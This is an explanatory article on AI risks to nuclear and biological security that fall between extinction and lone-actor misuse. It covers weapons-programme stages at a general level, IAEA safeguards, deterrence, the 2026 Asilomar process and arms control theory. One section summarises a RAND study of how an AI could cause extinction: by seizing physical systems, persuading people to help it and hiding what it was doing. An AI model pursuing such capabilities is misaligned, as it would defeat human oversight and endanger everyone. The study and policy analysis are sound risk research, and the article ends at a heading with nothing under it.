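# AI risks to nuclear and biological security between extinction and lone-actor misuse

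## What intermediate risks are, and how nuclear and biological weapons are restrained

Intermediate risks are dangers that artificial intelligence (AI) poses to nuclear and biological security and that fall between two better-known fears. One is that AI itself could cause human extinction. The other is that a person or group with little skill could use AI to build a weapon of mass destruction. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) drew this distinction in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, an article in the magazine Arms Control Today that followed an April 2026 conference of AI developers, officials and weapons experts. They call the unskilled bomb-maker the "bomb in a cave" and suggest that most AI-related nuclear and biological risks may lie between that case and extinction.

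In the extinction case, an AI system escapes its developers' control and kills everyone. In the "bomb in a cave" case, a terrorist group with no trained physicist or biologist gets everything it needs to know to make a weapon from a chatbot. Intermediate risks fall between these two. For example, a government that already runs uranium enrichment plants and employs weapons engineers might use AI to solve a problem that has held up its programme for years. This government already has expertise and nobody has lost control of the AI, yet the result may be one more nuclear-armed state.

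"Intermediate" risks are those that fall between extinction and lone-actor misuse in the debate about AI, and the term does not describe how much harm they could cause. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines a risk as catastrophic if it could cause, for example, several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order, and as existential if it threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. A nuclear war that began with a misread warning could easily be catastrophic in this sense without being existential.

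The boundaries of the category are slightly unclear. Shaw and his co-authors include technically weak states, terrorists, and a low-skilled attacker who causes a reactor meltdown in the same narrow worry. But elsewhere in the article, they list non-state actors who use AI to find weak points in civilian nuclear plants among the dangers that deserve a wider view. It is simpler to limit the lone-actor category to people who build a weapon and count attacks on facilities as intermediate, whatever the attacker's skill.

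### Structural risk and misuse by capable actors

Some intermediate risks can arise without a wrongdoer. These are usually called structural risks, a term from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Zwetsloot and Dafoe noticed that analysts sorted harms from AI into misuse, where someone uses the technology unethically or maliciously, and accident, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Both labels focus on the last step before the harm, either the culprit's act or the machine's failure. A structural risk arises earlier, when a technology changes the incentives and situation of many actors so that even competent people with decent aims come under pressure to make dangerous choices.

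Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the railways of 1914, which worked as designed and were not misused. On one prominent account of the First World War, interlocking timetables meant governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped to widen a war that many leaders entered for defensive reasons. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

A rough test of whether a danger is structural is whether it would go away if one person or one government behaved differently. If a terrorist cell loses interest in a pathogen, the risk from that cell is gone. Where the danger is structural, somebody else in the same position would probably do much the same thing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural danger to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

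Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main security example, from 2019, is nuclear. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. AI might help a state collect and process enough data to track missiles and submarines that used to be safe from attack. The state whose forces were now exposed would have a reason to act early in a crisis, before it lost them, even if it wanted only to defend itself. AI would then have raised the chance of war, even though the fighting itself could involve no AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this was.

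The term "structural risk" has since been used more loosely, and Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* tries to restore its earlier meaning. The paper treats structure as a perspective one can take on any risk. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is "structural", but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a given danger. In most real cases, incentives combine with other causes, such as malice. For example, a laboratory under commercial pressure might release a model too early, and a malicious user might then exploit it.

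Common classifications of AI risk don't cover this well. Chin rates six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions, and classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm as intentional, caused by a single agent, and linear, meaning that the cause leads directly to the result. That profile fits the bomb in a cave well, but not a nuclear crisis between two governments that both want to avoid war. Such a crisis would have to go under Chin's separate heading of geopolitical risk.

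Intermediate risks fall roughly into two kinds, misuse and structural risks. Misuse includes a state using AI to work through a weapon design, a trained team using it to alter a pathogen, and a group using it to plan an attack on a reactor. These cases differ from a lone actor building a bomb in a cave only in the skill or aims of the people involved. The loss of secure retaliation is a structural risk, as is most of what could go wrong when AI changes how governments interpret each other's intentions. Some cases have both aspects. For example, a government might start a weapons programme because a rival's advances in AI had made its existing defences look weak.

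The division matters for policy because customer checks and tighter security around models can keep a capability from a particular malicious user, but they don't address a situation that pushes every government in the same direction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe look to shared norms and institutions to address such situations.

### The stages of a nuclear weapons programme

A proliferation pathway is the series of steps a state or group takes to acquire a weapon, from research and materials to production and delivery. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study with funding from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, points out that a proliferator has to master every step. Help with one step is of little use to someone stuck at another.

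For a nuclear weapon the steps are these:

- **Fissile material.** The programme needs uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of the useful isotope, uranium-235, and enrichment plants raise that share. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant has to separate it.
- **Design.** Engineers work out a device that will explode reliably. The underlying science is in the open literature, but governments classify the details that matter.
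- **Manufacture.** Workshops shape the nuclear material and make the other components to very fine tolerances, and the state may want to test the result.
- **Delivery.** The finished weapon has to fit a missile or an aircraft, and the state needs a reliable way to control it.

Obtaining fissile material has been the most important barrier to building nuclear weapons. Bajema and Zarka call acquiring and processing it the fundamental challenge, one that takes vast resources, infrastructure and expertise. AI may help run an enrichment plant more efficiently, but it cannot itself produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium.

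The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes around the world, publishes the amounts involved. It plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which its 2022 Safeguards Glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which the manufacture of a nuclear explosive device cannot be ruled out. The glossary also estimates how long it takes to turn the material into finished metal components, called the conversion time.

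| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from other unirradiated forms; 1–3 months from irradiated fuel |
| High enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20%, including natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months |

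The conversion times are deliberately short. They assume that all the plants exist, the processes work, and every non-nuclear part of the weapon is ready and tested. They therefore indicate how quickly inspectors would have to notice a theft or diversion in the worst case, but not how long a new programme takes.

Before the US strikes of June 2025, Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises ‘proliferation’ fears over Iran sites* (2026). That stockpile, which took an industrial enrichment programme to produce, contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

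The IAEA's significant quantity is a planning threshold shaped by the agency's budget, though writers often wrongly describe it as the minimum needed for a bomb. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg, because the department makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which the underfunded agency could hardly afford. Even at 4 kg, obtaining the material would remain a barrier, because somebody would still have to produce, buy or steal kilograms of a substance that very few plants can make.

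### The stages of a biological weapons programme

A biological weapons programme begins with design, which can mean simply choosing a known pathogen or trying to modify one. The developers then acquire the organism and equipment, and produce the pathogen in quantity. Weaponisation makes the product able to survive storage and release, and delivery brings it to the target.

Biological weapons have no equivalent of fissile material. Living agents multiply, so a small sample can grow into a large stock, and much of the equipment is also used in vaccine plants and university departments. Bajema and Zarka observe that biological weapons development overlaps with a large commercial sector in a way that nuclear weapons development never has.

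With biological weapons, the difficulty comes later in the process. The specialists Bajema and Zarka consulted saw the persistent obstacles as growing, stabilising and weaponising living organisms, and the unpredictability of releasing them in the open. This generalisation is less well supported than the one about fissile material, because few cases of biological weapons proliferation are on record and states have almost always kept their programmes secret.

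Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey, explains much of the difficulty. A technician uses it to see that a culture is going wrong or to rescue an experiment when a step fails. Nuclear programmes depend on it as well. AI can record some of what experts know and suggest fixes, but Bajema and Zarka doubt that it can replace hands-on experience. They expect it to be most useful in early research and design, whereas biological programmes have usually stalled at other stages.

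Their material is less consistent on this point than their summary. They report limited impact on scaling up production in one place, but elsewhere they report that specialists saw AI and automation as a major help with it, especially for well-resourced programmes. The two statements may refer to different actors, and the second is more relevant to intermediate risks.

The study's method also calls for some caution. It relied on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and comparing specialists' judgements where data are scarce. Most of the core biological questions had 29 to 53 respondents and the nuclear ones had 20 to 42. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries. Bajema and Zarka published in September 2025 and warned that progress in AI could quickly change their assessment.

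### What the treaties and the inspectors do

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) treats China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III requires each of them to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Article VI commits the parties to pursue disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The treaty is still in force, although its 2026 review conference ended without an agreed document.

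Safeguards are the IAEA's inspections and accounting, which aim to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. A plant's operator declares what material it holds. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the records, install seals and cameras, and take environmental samples. They visit often enough that a significant quantity should not be able to disappear unnoticed between inspections. The IAEA's stated objective is to deter the spread of nuclear weapons through early detection. Inspectors cannot stop a determined government, but they can warn others and, according to the US Department of Energy (2021), give states a basis for judging compliance.

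Nuclear security protects materials and facilities against theft and sabotage by intruders and disloyal staff. It is easy to confuse with safeguards, which guard against the state itself.

How much inspectors can see depends on the agreement. A comprehensive agreement covers all the nuclear material in a country, but the checks depend heavily on what the government declares. An additional protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places, so they can also look for undeclared activities. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, including 137 that also had an additional protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in only 75 states. The count was again 75 for 2025, with evaluations still open for 63 states, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, which the European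 Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) published in June 2026. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, inspectors check only particular facilities and items in India, Israel and Pakistan, and selected facilities under voluntary agreements in the five nuclear-weapon states.

Inspectors can also lose access. The IAEA (2026) told its Board of Governors that it had been unable to verify Iran's 440 kg of highly enriched uranium since June 2025. For a year, nobody outside Iran could confirm the location of about ten significant quantities of material, even though Iran's safeguards agreement was still legally in force.

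The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the convention has no verification system and no inspectorate with the right to visit sites. The reason is partly technical. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and a missing eight kilograms could be enough for a bomb. But a fermenter that makes vaccine today could make something else next month, and inspectors can learn very little from the amount of an organism in a freezer. Shaw and colleagues fear that with AI, a dangerous biological capability could appear before anyone can confidently say that a weapons programme exists.

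### Deterrence between nuclear-armed states

The NPT and its inspectors mostly restrain states that have no nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation is the main restraint on the use of existing arsenals, which is why second-strike capability matters so much.

The threat to it is counterforce, an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. The attacker tries to destroy missiles, bombers, submarines or command posts before the other side can use them, which requires knowing where they are. Better surveillance therefore makes counterforce more tempting, even if no government announces such a plan.

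Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to build up its forces quickly. Either incentive can arise without the other. A state that doubts its ability to retaliate may feel pressure to fire early in a crisis, while in peacetime it may build more warheads or keep its forces on higher alert. These steps are a clear example of structural risk, because each makes sense for the state that takes it but leaves its rival less secure, which gives the rival reason to respond in kind.

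Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people and systems that warn of attack, support decisions and transmit orders. Bajema and Zarka report that several nuclear-armed states are already testing or deploying AI in NC3 for tasks including early warning and targeting. One danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. An officer who has seen a warning system give the right answer a thousand times may not question it when it is wrong, and may have only minutes to do so. Software that works well can also cause harm. If its output convinces leaders that they have a brief advantage over an opponent, they may act on that advantage.

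### Uplift, frontier models and biological design tools

Uplift is the increase in what an actor can achieve with AI over what the same actor could achieve without it. An alarming answer from a model provides no uplift to a scientist who already knew it or could have found it in a library in an afternoon. Bajema and Zarka use the word more narrowly, for help to novices, and speak of "raising the ceiling" when AI extends what skilled and well-resourced programmes can do. The broader sense covers both. Intermediate risks mostly involve the second kind of help, and tests with novices measure little of it.

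Two kinds of AI model matter for biology. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT. It draws on a vast range of text and other data, and can explain a method, search the literature, write software or help plan a project for almost anyone who asks. A biological design tool uses biological data, such as protein sequences and genomes, to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological components. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. Such tools mainly help people who already have training, because the output is of little use to someone who does not know which protein to ask about or what to do with the answer.

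The boundary between the two kinds of model is getting less clear, because a frontier model that can operate other software can run a specialised tool for a user who would struggle with it alone. Somebody still has to test the design that either kind of model produces. Users could do this through cloud laboratories, which are automated laboratories where customers order experiments and run them remotely. Shaw and his co-authors single out the pairing of AI models with cloud laboratories, because it could turn biological design from a specialist's craft into something closer to a workflow with an assistant.

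## The case for looking between extinction and lone-actor misuse

Some arms control specialists think the debate about AI and weapons of mass destruction pays too little attention to governments and skilled teams. A leading advocate of this view is the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), part of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies at Monterey, California. CNS researchers take seriously the fears of extinction and of terrorists using chatbots, but they argue that capable actors can do more with AI than novices can, and that capable actors should be restrained before they come to depend on it.

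Most testing of AI models currently focuses on other risks. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, told the Harvard Gazette in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that AI companies and the institutes that oversee them are mainly concerned with biological, chemical and cyber risk. A crisis in which AI leads one nuclear-armed government to misread another doesn't fit any of these categories. Even NTI, which specializes in nuclear and biological security, has a different emphasis, stressing in *AI & Tech* that cheaper and more accessible technology is empowering non-state groups, startups and individuals.

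### The Asilomar conference of April 2026

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) brought the two fields together on 8–9 April 2026 at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in Pacific Grove, California. More than 100 people attended from AI companies, US national laboratories, foreign ministries, universities and research institutes, according to the center's report, *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026). The organisers chose the site for its history. Biologists met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, a new technology whose risks were poorly understood, and Asilomar has been associated with scientific self-governance ever since.

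*Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), an agenda from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), lists Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, as the keynote speaker. The opening panel included Rebecca Hersman, former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency; Mallory Stewart, a former US assistant secretary of state; and Filippa Lentzos, a biological weapons specialist at King's College London. Speakers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Swiss foreign ministry joined a session on stopping states and non-state actors from using AI to acquire weapons. On the second day, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen and Stephen Herzog of CNS discussed how AI might affect escalation. Smaller groups discussed proliferation forecasting, biological threats, governance,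 and perspectives on South Asia, China, Europe and Russia.

The agenda also included weaker actors. Its first question was how AI had changed states' acquisition and use of nuclear weapons, and its second was whether AI had had a "comparable impact" for non-state actors. The second question covered crude bombs, sabotage of nuclear facilities, and attempts to trick a nuclear-armed state into using its weapons.

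CNS calls the continuing effort the Asilomar process. In June 2026 the conference secretariat published seven principles in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). CNS plans a second conference for April 2027 with the UN institute and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. According to Shaw and colleagues, several states and leading AI companies have endorsed the need for the process.

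### From capable actors to early restraint

A chatbot cannot remove the material and industrial barriers to a nuclear weapon, but a government that has already overcome most of them may be stuck on a few technical problems that AI could help solve. Shaw and colleagues cite Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, for the possibility that AI could eventually help technically advanced states overcome such problems. They add that states with nuclear weapons might use purpose-built AI to design more sophisticated warheads.

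This step is less convincing for biology, where no scarce material holds a small group back. Shaw and his co-authors accept that the worry about weak actors is legitimate there. *The fast and the deadly* (2024), a European Leadership Network article for a German Foreign Office conference in June 2024, goes further and claims that AI can give people who lack the necessary knowledge the means to produce toxic substances or even fissile materials. The claim about fissile materials is hard to believe, because an enrichment programme needs more than knowledge.

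The governments best able to use AI for weapons work may not want to, or may fear the consequences. The first step therefore shows where AI could make the most difference, but not who is most likely to misuse it.

Arms control has usually limited objects, such as missiles, that inspectors or satellites can count. But two countries could both install AI software that sorts warning data and recommends responses without changing how many missiles they have. A treaty that limited missiles would not cover the software, even though the software might matter more in a crisis than another ten missiles. Shaw and his co-authors argue that the threat depends far less on the AI model than on who uses it, what information it can access and which decisions people let it shape.

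New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* gives the example of an extreme form of automation bias, in which officers overwhelmed by a fast-moving crisis might effectively hand over their judgement to an AI system, even though a human still formally makes each decision. A ban on all AI in nuclear forces would remove this danger, but it would also rule out beneficial uses. Stanford researcher Herbert Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that AI could make maintenance and planning more efficient.

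Third, AI could change the capabilities of a state or team long before there is a weapon to find. Shaw and his co-authors warn that in biology, monitors may not know where to look until risky work is well under way. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies often learn of a new capability long before governments do. Its example comes from the day before the conference, when Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Anthropic made that decision itself. Herzog and his co-authors instead want a standing forum where developers who notice new capabilities can meet weapons experts who can judge how dangerous those capabilities are.

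Restraint is therefore easiest before adoption. A military that has never used AI to select targets gives up little by promising not to. Once it has trained its staff and built its plans around such a system, giving the system up would mean rebuilding its old procedures and trusting its rivals to do the same. Shaw and his co-authors say that the room for restraint narrows considerably once companies release a capability, nuclear planners adopt it, or it becomes part of biological infrastructure.

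Shaw and his co-authors call their proposal **anticipatory arms control**, which means seeking restraint before a technology is already militarised or difficult to restrict. It would involve governments and the companies that decide whether and how to release a model. Under one of the Asilomar principles, for example, developers would assess before release whether a model could lower the barriers to building or using weapons. Shaw and his co-authors do not think the limitations of current models are a good reason to wait, since markets and military competition both reward speed.

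People know least about a technology when it is easiest to restrain. A government that acts early may therefore restrict something harmless or useful, such as a tool for vaccine research, and miss the use that turns out to be dangerous. The standing forum would partly address this, because its members could revise their judgements as evidence came in. It would still have to persuade companies to give up revenue based on a forecast.

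Herzog also wrote *From Proliferation to Restraint* for the 2026 special issue on AI and weapons of mass destruction of *The Nonproliferation Review*, the journal of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS). The essay proposes what its subtitle calls a "process-based approach", and CNS says it lays out the many ways in which AI is fundamentally reshaping the politics of these weapons. That could be true even if AI has so far done little for weapons engineers, because governments may respond to what they think a rival's AI can do. But a change in politics goes well beyond the technical help that Bajema and Zarka expected from AI.

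### Why formal agreements on AI are difficult

Shaw and his co-authors doubt that states can negotiate a treaty on AI, however important it is. They rely on a 2023 study by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Almost every military technology has a civilian use, yet states have limited many of them, so Vaynman and Volpe asked which kinds of dual-use technology are hard for states to agree to limit.

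Vaynman and Volpe looked at two properties of a technology. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. States need close inspections to catch cheating when distinguishability is low. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors who check one thing learn a great deal about others, so states are reluctant to let them in. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies this way, and because some changed over time, there were 29 cases.

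| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for agreement. Example: long-range missiles from 1970 | Agreements possible if inspections are limited or absent. Example: warships |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Agreements possible with intrusive inspections. Example: nuclear technology | Agreements almost always fail. Examples: cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953 |

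Nuclear technology shows why both properties matter. The same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so states cannot verify much from a distance. But an inspector who visits an enrichment plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, which helps explain why governments accepted IAEA inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. To check that a country was not using a model for targeting, inspectors would need to examine software that might also run other weapons and commercial products. Of the five cases already in the dead zone, only biotechnology produced a major agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has no verification system, which is consistent with their argument.

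The history of space technology supports the case for acting early. In the 1960s, satellites had few uses, and US intelligence could tell what most Soviet ones were for. The superpowers agreed to the Outer Space Treaty in 1967. By the late 1970s, satellites had many more uses, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed.

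Long-range rockets became easier to limit over time. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the 1970s missiles sat in silos and looked different from space launchers, and the superpowers agreed to limit them. Whether early restraint is easier therefore depends on whether a technology's military uses are becoming harder or easier to distinguish from its civilian ones. AI looks more like space, because it is spreading through the economy and its military uses are not becoming easier to identify.

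It may already be too late to act early on AI as a whole, but states could still reach agreement on particular uses, such as the role of AI in nuclear launch decisions. CNAS (2022) similarly argues that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that states might prohibit or regulate specific uses. Such limits have a mixed record. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has worked well so far, while attempts to restrict submarine warfare and the bombing of cities did not last.

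Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states focus on managing behaviour when they cannot limit capabilities. They acknowledge that this has a serious drawback, because states can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done. Anticipatory arms control is meant to act much earlier, so it has to rely heavily on companies and governments to restrain themselves, with few reliable ways for anyone else to check.

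### Does most of the risk lie in the middle?

Shaw and his co-authors write that the Asilomar meeting "clarified" that most AI-related nuclear and biological risks may lie between extinction and misuse by a lone actor. The "may" is needed because the conference did not measure where the risks lie. The agenda lists no survey, vote or ranking of risks. It also lists no session on AI systems escaping human control, so participants had no structured opportunity to compare the risks in between with the risk of extinction. The secretariat adopted the seven principles based on the discussions, not a poll of the participants.

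The choice of participants matters too. Shaw and his co-authors say that the next phase must include people who are not already convinced that AI will shape global security. An event organised by a nonproliferation centre is also likely to attract people who work on states, treaties and deterrence. Their judgement is useful, but a fair test would also need to include specialists in AI safety and terrorism and record each group's answers separately, as some practitioner surveys try to do.

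"Most" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the number of different scenarios, which would make the claim almost trivially true, because the middle contains everything except two narrow cases. It could also refer to expected harm, but counting scenarios is a poor way to estimate that. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are ten intermediate scenarios, each with a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people. Their combined expected death toll would be 100,000, compared with eight million for a single extinction scenario with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people. Different figures could easily reverse the result, and the Asilomar documents contain none.

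Elsewhere in the article, Shaw and his co-authors make a more modest claim that is easier to defend, that "much practical work" lies between the two camps. If companies already test whether their models help novices, and other researchers already study loss of control, an extra analyst might achieve more by studying how AI affects nuclear warning or a state's weapons laboratories. But this argument depends on those risks being neglected, and neglected risks can still be small.

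### Is the category too broad?

A team that alters a pathogen and a general who trusts a faulty warning have little in common. The category groups them together mainly because neither fits under extinction or lone-actor misuse. Specialists often prefer to divide the subject. For example, *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan et al., 2025) covers military AI, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear decision-making in separate sections, mostly by different authors.

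Even within biology, no single policy will work against every actor. RAND (2026) finds that cutting off access to key materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources. A state programme or a well-funded group can work around such barriers, and may respond more to higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught. This supports CNS's point that capable actors need separate attention. It also suggests that "intermediate risks" is too broad a category for choosing a defence, since a greater chance of getting caught would not stop a general from trusting a faulty warning.

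AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* raises a related objection. AI can make it easier for a country to acquire weapons of mass destruction, but so can having more physics PhDs, and nobody regulates doctorates like weapons. The comparison is imperfect, because training physicists takes years, while a single company's release can reach many countries at once. But if any technical help to a state counts as an AI risk, the category has no clear limit. It needs a threshold of uplift, which the Asilomar principles don't set.

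Herzog and his co-authors reasonably reply that although AI will affect nuclear and biological threats in different ways, these threats share problems of governance. Private companies develop the relevant models faster than institutions can adapt, and neither the companies nor the weapons experts can judge the danger alone. These shared problems justify bringing the two groups together in one forum, but they do not help the forum decide whether to spend its next year on nuclear warning systems or on cloud laboratories.

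Shaw and his co-authors themselves complain that nuclear and biological arms control can be overlooked at the large international summits on AI safety and military AI because the agendas are so broad. A particular danger could be overlooked in the Asilomar process for the same reason, unless its members compare specific pathways and say which ones they would address first.

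## The cases for putting extinction first and misuse first

Some people put extinction first and others put misuse first, but neither group denies that intermediate risks exist. The argument for putting extinction first is that a disaster humanity cannot recover from is far worse than any it can survive. The argument for putting misuse first is that AI help to small groups is unusually hard to deter and unusually easy to test for, so AI developers can do the most good by working to prevent it.

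### The expected-loss argument for extinction

The case for putting extinction first starts from the difference between catastrophic and existential risk. On this view, even a small chance of extinction can outweigh a much larger chance of a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction in a RAND assessment that followed a 2022 US law on global catastrophic risk.

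The usual way to compare these risks is by expected loss, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills 800 million people and a 0.01 per cent chance that AI kills all eight billion. Suppose also that a trillion more people will eventually be born if humanity survives.

| Scenario | Probability | Expected loss, counting only people alive now | Expected loss, counting future people too |
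|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, after which humanity recovers | 1% | 8 million | 8 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.01% | 0.8 million | about 101 million |
| Nuclear war, with a 1-in-100 chance that later generations die out | 1% | 8 million | about 108 million |

The war is ten times worse than extinction by AI if only people alive now count, but extinction is more than twelve times worse than a war from which humanity recovers if the trillion future people count as well. The ranking depends mainly on how many future people count, and with these figures it changes above 72 billion. Someone who thinks that people who are never born lose nothing will reject the argument for putting extinction first, however large the number. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the academic literature, covers this debate and the possible causes of extinction.

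The last row of the table shows why people who put extinction first still care about intermediate risks. More than nine-tenths of the expected loss from the war in that row comes from the small chance that humanity never recovers, and the rest comes from the 800 million immediate deaths.

80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a guide for people choosing careers that address large global problems, applies this reasoning to cyberattacks. It argues that even the most damaging cyberattack on a society would come nowhere near causing extinction on its own. The existential danger is that a cyberattack might trigger a nuclear launch or give a malicious group the information it needs for a biological weapon. The guide applies similar reasoning to war between great powers. It puts the chance of such a war before 2050 at one in three, and considers extinction more likely if the states involved have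 new weapons of mass destruction.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* describes several ways AI could make war more dangerous. Rapid weapons development could convince great powers that they face an all-or-nothing contest. AI could also lead to weapons more destructive than nuclear ones, or automated systems could miscalculate and undermine deterrence. The risk from automated systems is close to the structural risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, but the Center lists it among routes to global catastrophe or extinction.

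The two approaches differ most over dangers only weakly connected to extinction. For example, if AI helped one more state build a small nuclear arsenal, millions of people could eventually die in a regional war. An arms control specialist would probably treat that as a top priority. Someone who puts extinction first would judge it by how much it raised the chance of human extinction, and might conclude that the increase was very small.

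Nobody has good data on how likely such a war is to lead to later extinction. If the chance that later generations die out after the hypothetical war is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, its expected loss falls from about 108 million to 9 million. The argument therefore gives a clear reason to care about extinction, but much less clear guidance on how to rank the dangers that might contribute to it.

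### RAND's study of extinction scenarios

A 2025 RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examined how AI might kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to prove themselves wrong.

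The team asked only whether an AI system could kill every human being. It set aside whether a system would want to, and it did not count societal collapse. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) called the exercise a war game, but Vermeer describes it as an analysis of how AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate.

Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. The team assumed that AI had somehow become able to launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. People are too numerous and widely scattered for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Even if AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. The team concluded that some people would most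 likely survive and might rebuild.

The team thought pathogens could plausibly cause extinction, though with difficulty. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and that AI could help spread it quickly around the world. But some communities would isolate themselves, and AI would have to find a way to kill them too.

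The team found that ordinary global warming would not cause extinction even if AI accelerated it, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap much more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. AI would have to organise production on that scale without international monitors stopping it.

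According to Vermeer, none of these scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society had collapsed. The team thought the attempt would fail if any one was missing. Vermeer still finds it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

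These findings weaken one reason for treating intermediate nuclear risks as a route to extinction. If launching every warhead would probably leave survivors, a war that began with a misread warning probably would too. The findings support concern about biology more strongly, and biology is also the area of new weapons technology that worries 80,000 Hours most.

However, the study does not estimate how likely any scenario is, and its three researchers may have missed a way for AI to cause extinction. It also covers indirect effects only briefly. A nuclear war could leave the survivors less able to contain a later pandemic, or a tense arms race could lead governments to deploy AI systems they do not fully control. An extinction-first analyst could accept all of RAND's findings and still worry about nuclear crises for these reasons.

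Vermeer's recommendations would also reduce intermediate risks. He favours fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance, and he would invest in AI safety research even if extinction is unlikely. He opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its likely benefits and the danger is highly uncertain.

### The case for putting misuse first

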